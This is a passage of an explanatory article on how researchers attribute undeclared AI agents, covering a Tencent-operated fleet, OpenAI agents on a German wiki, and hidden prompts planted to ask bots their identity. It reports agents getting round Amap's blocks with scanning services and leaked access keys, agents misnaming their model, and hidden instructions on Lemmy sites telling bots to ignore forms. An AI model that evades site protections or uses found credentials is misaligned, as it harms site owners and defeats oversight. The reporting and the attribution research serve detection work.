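- **Timing.** One request reached its inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before the address appeared anywhere in public. An outsider could not have known where to send it.
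- **The proxy's name.** Nine requests had passed through a server called "hysandbox-ats". "Hy" suggests Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, but whoever runs such a server can call it anything.
- **The code's style.** The agents had labelled 211 scans "claude". One classifier put the likelihood of Claude at 0%, and another ranked Tencent's Hy4 first.

The timing is the best of these because it doesn't depend on names the agents or their operator chose. It links the program to the environment that created the inbox, though not to Tencent as a company. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) stresses that anyone can rent space on Tencent Cloud and that no record identified the model.

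Tencent then acknowledged that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, but denied that the agents were Hunyuan models, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. The researchers had therefore found the right operator, but their evidence about the model was probably misleading, unless Tencent's denial is wrong. Tencent has an interest in distancing its own models from the affair, but the classifiers behind the researchers' evidence had only been tested on a small scale.

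The agents' behaviour also suggested they were more than a simple script. When Amap blocked ordinary requests, they turned to scanning services, a translation site and access keys they found in public code. Tencent's confirmation makes it unlikely that a programmer wrote all these fallbacks in advance.

Another group found undeclared agents through the edit history of a German-language wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts on the site, which had only 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers also used the history to restore deleted pages. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* says the activity began in May 2026, so the agents had been posting in public for months before outsiders reported it.

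Both groups depended on services that publish their records, but email providers keep their logs private. If an undeclared agent had sent the 157 kindness emails, no public record would have shown the rise in activity, and an outsider would have had to learn of it from a recipient.

### Asking the agent who it is

The Swarmchasers noticed an agent using the word "fleet", which the group had coined, and concluded that the agents were reading their report. The group added text, invisible to human readers, that invited bots to write to an inbox for help and asked which model they were, what their task was and who operated them.

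Several agents told researchers they were Claude, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. The researchers thought it more likely that Tencent had given other models instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. A model may also give the wrong name without such instructions. In a small test that Tom's Hardware describes, Tencent's Hy3 said it was Claude in 29 of 36 answers.

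So the replies were good evidence that language models were reading the page, but they didn't reliably show which models. The same uncertainty weakens the case against OpenAI on the German wiki, where the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. But collusion.wiki reports that their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out about it, which is consistent with the agents' claim.

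Some websites routinely test for bots with hidden or oddly worded instructions. The second email to Schneier describes a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, the agent found eight with an instruction meant for machines. One told bots to ignore the rest of the form and answer a sum. Another used invisible characters to tell them to list "safety" as an interest. These are the agent's own findings, but it published its tool so that others could check them.

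Someone who suspected an email came from an agent could put a similar instruction in the reply. This would have been little help with the Village's agents, which often don't read their mail, and it would also catch people who use a chatbot to draft replies.

Publishing such a trap can also make it stop working. After the preliminary report on the Tencent fleet came out, someone left a note in one of the agents' inboxes citing the report and advising the operator to change its infrastructure. The agents returned after a pause of about eight hours and kept using the same inbox, so the advice had no visible effect.

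Researchers still treat the final distinction, between an agent acting on its own and one that a person is steering, as an open problem. In its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), scheduled for 11 to 13 December, Apart Research asks participants to collect real traces of agents, simulate agents whose type is known in advance, and work out how to tell the types apart. Researchers could use the simulations to count how often a method gets the answer wrong, which they can't do with the Pike case or the Tencent fleet.
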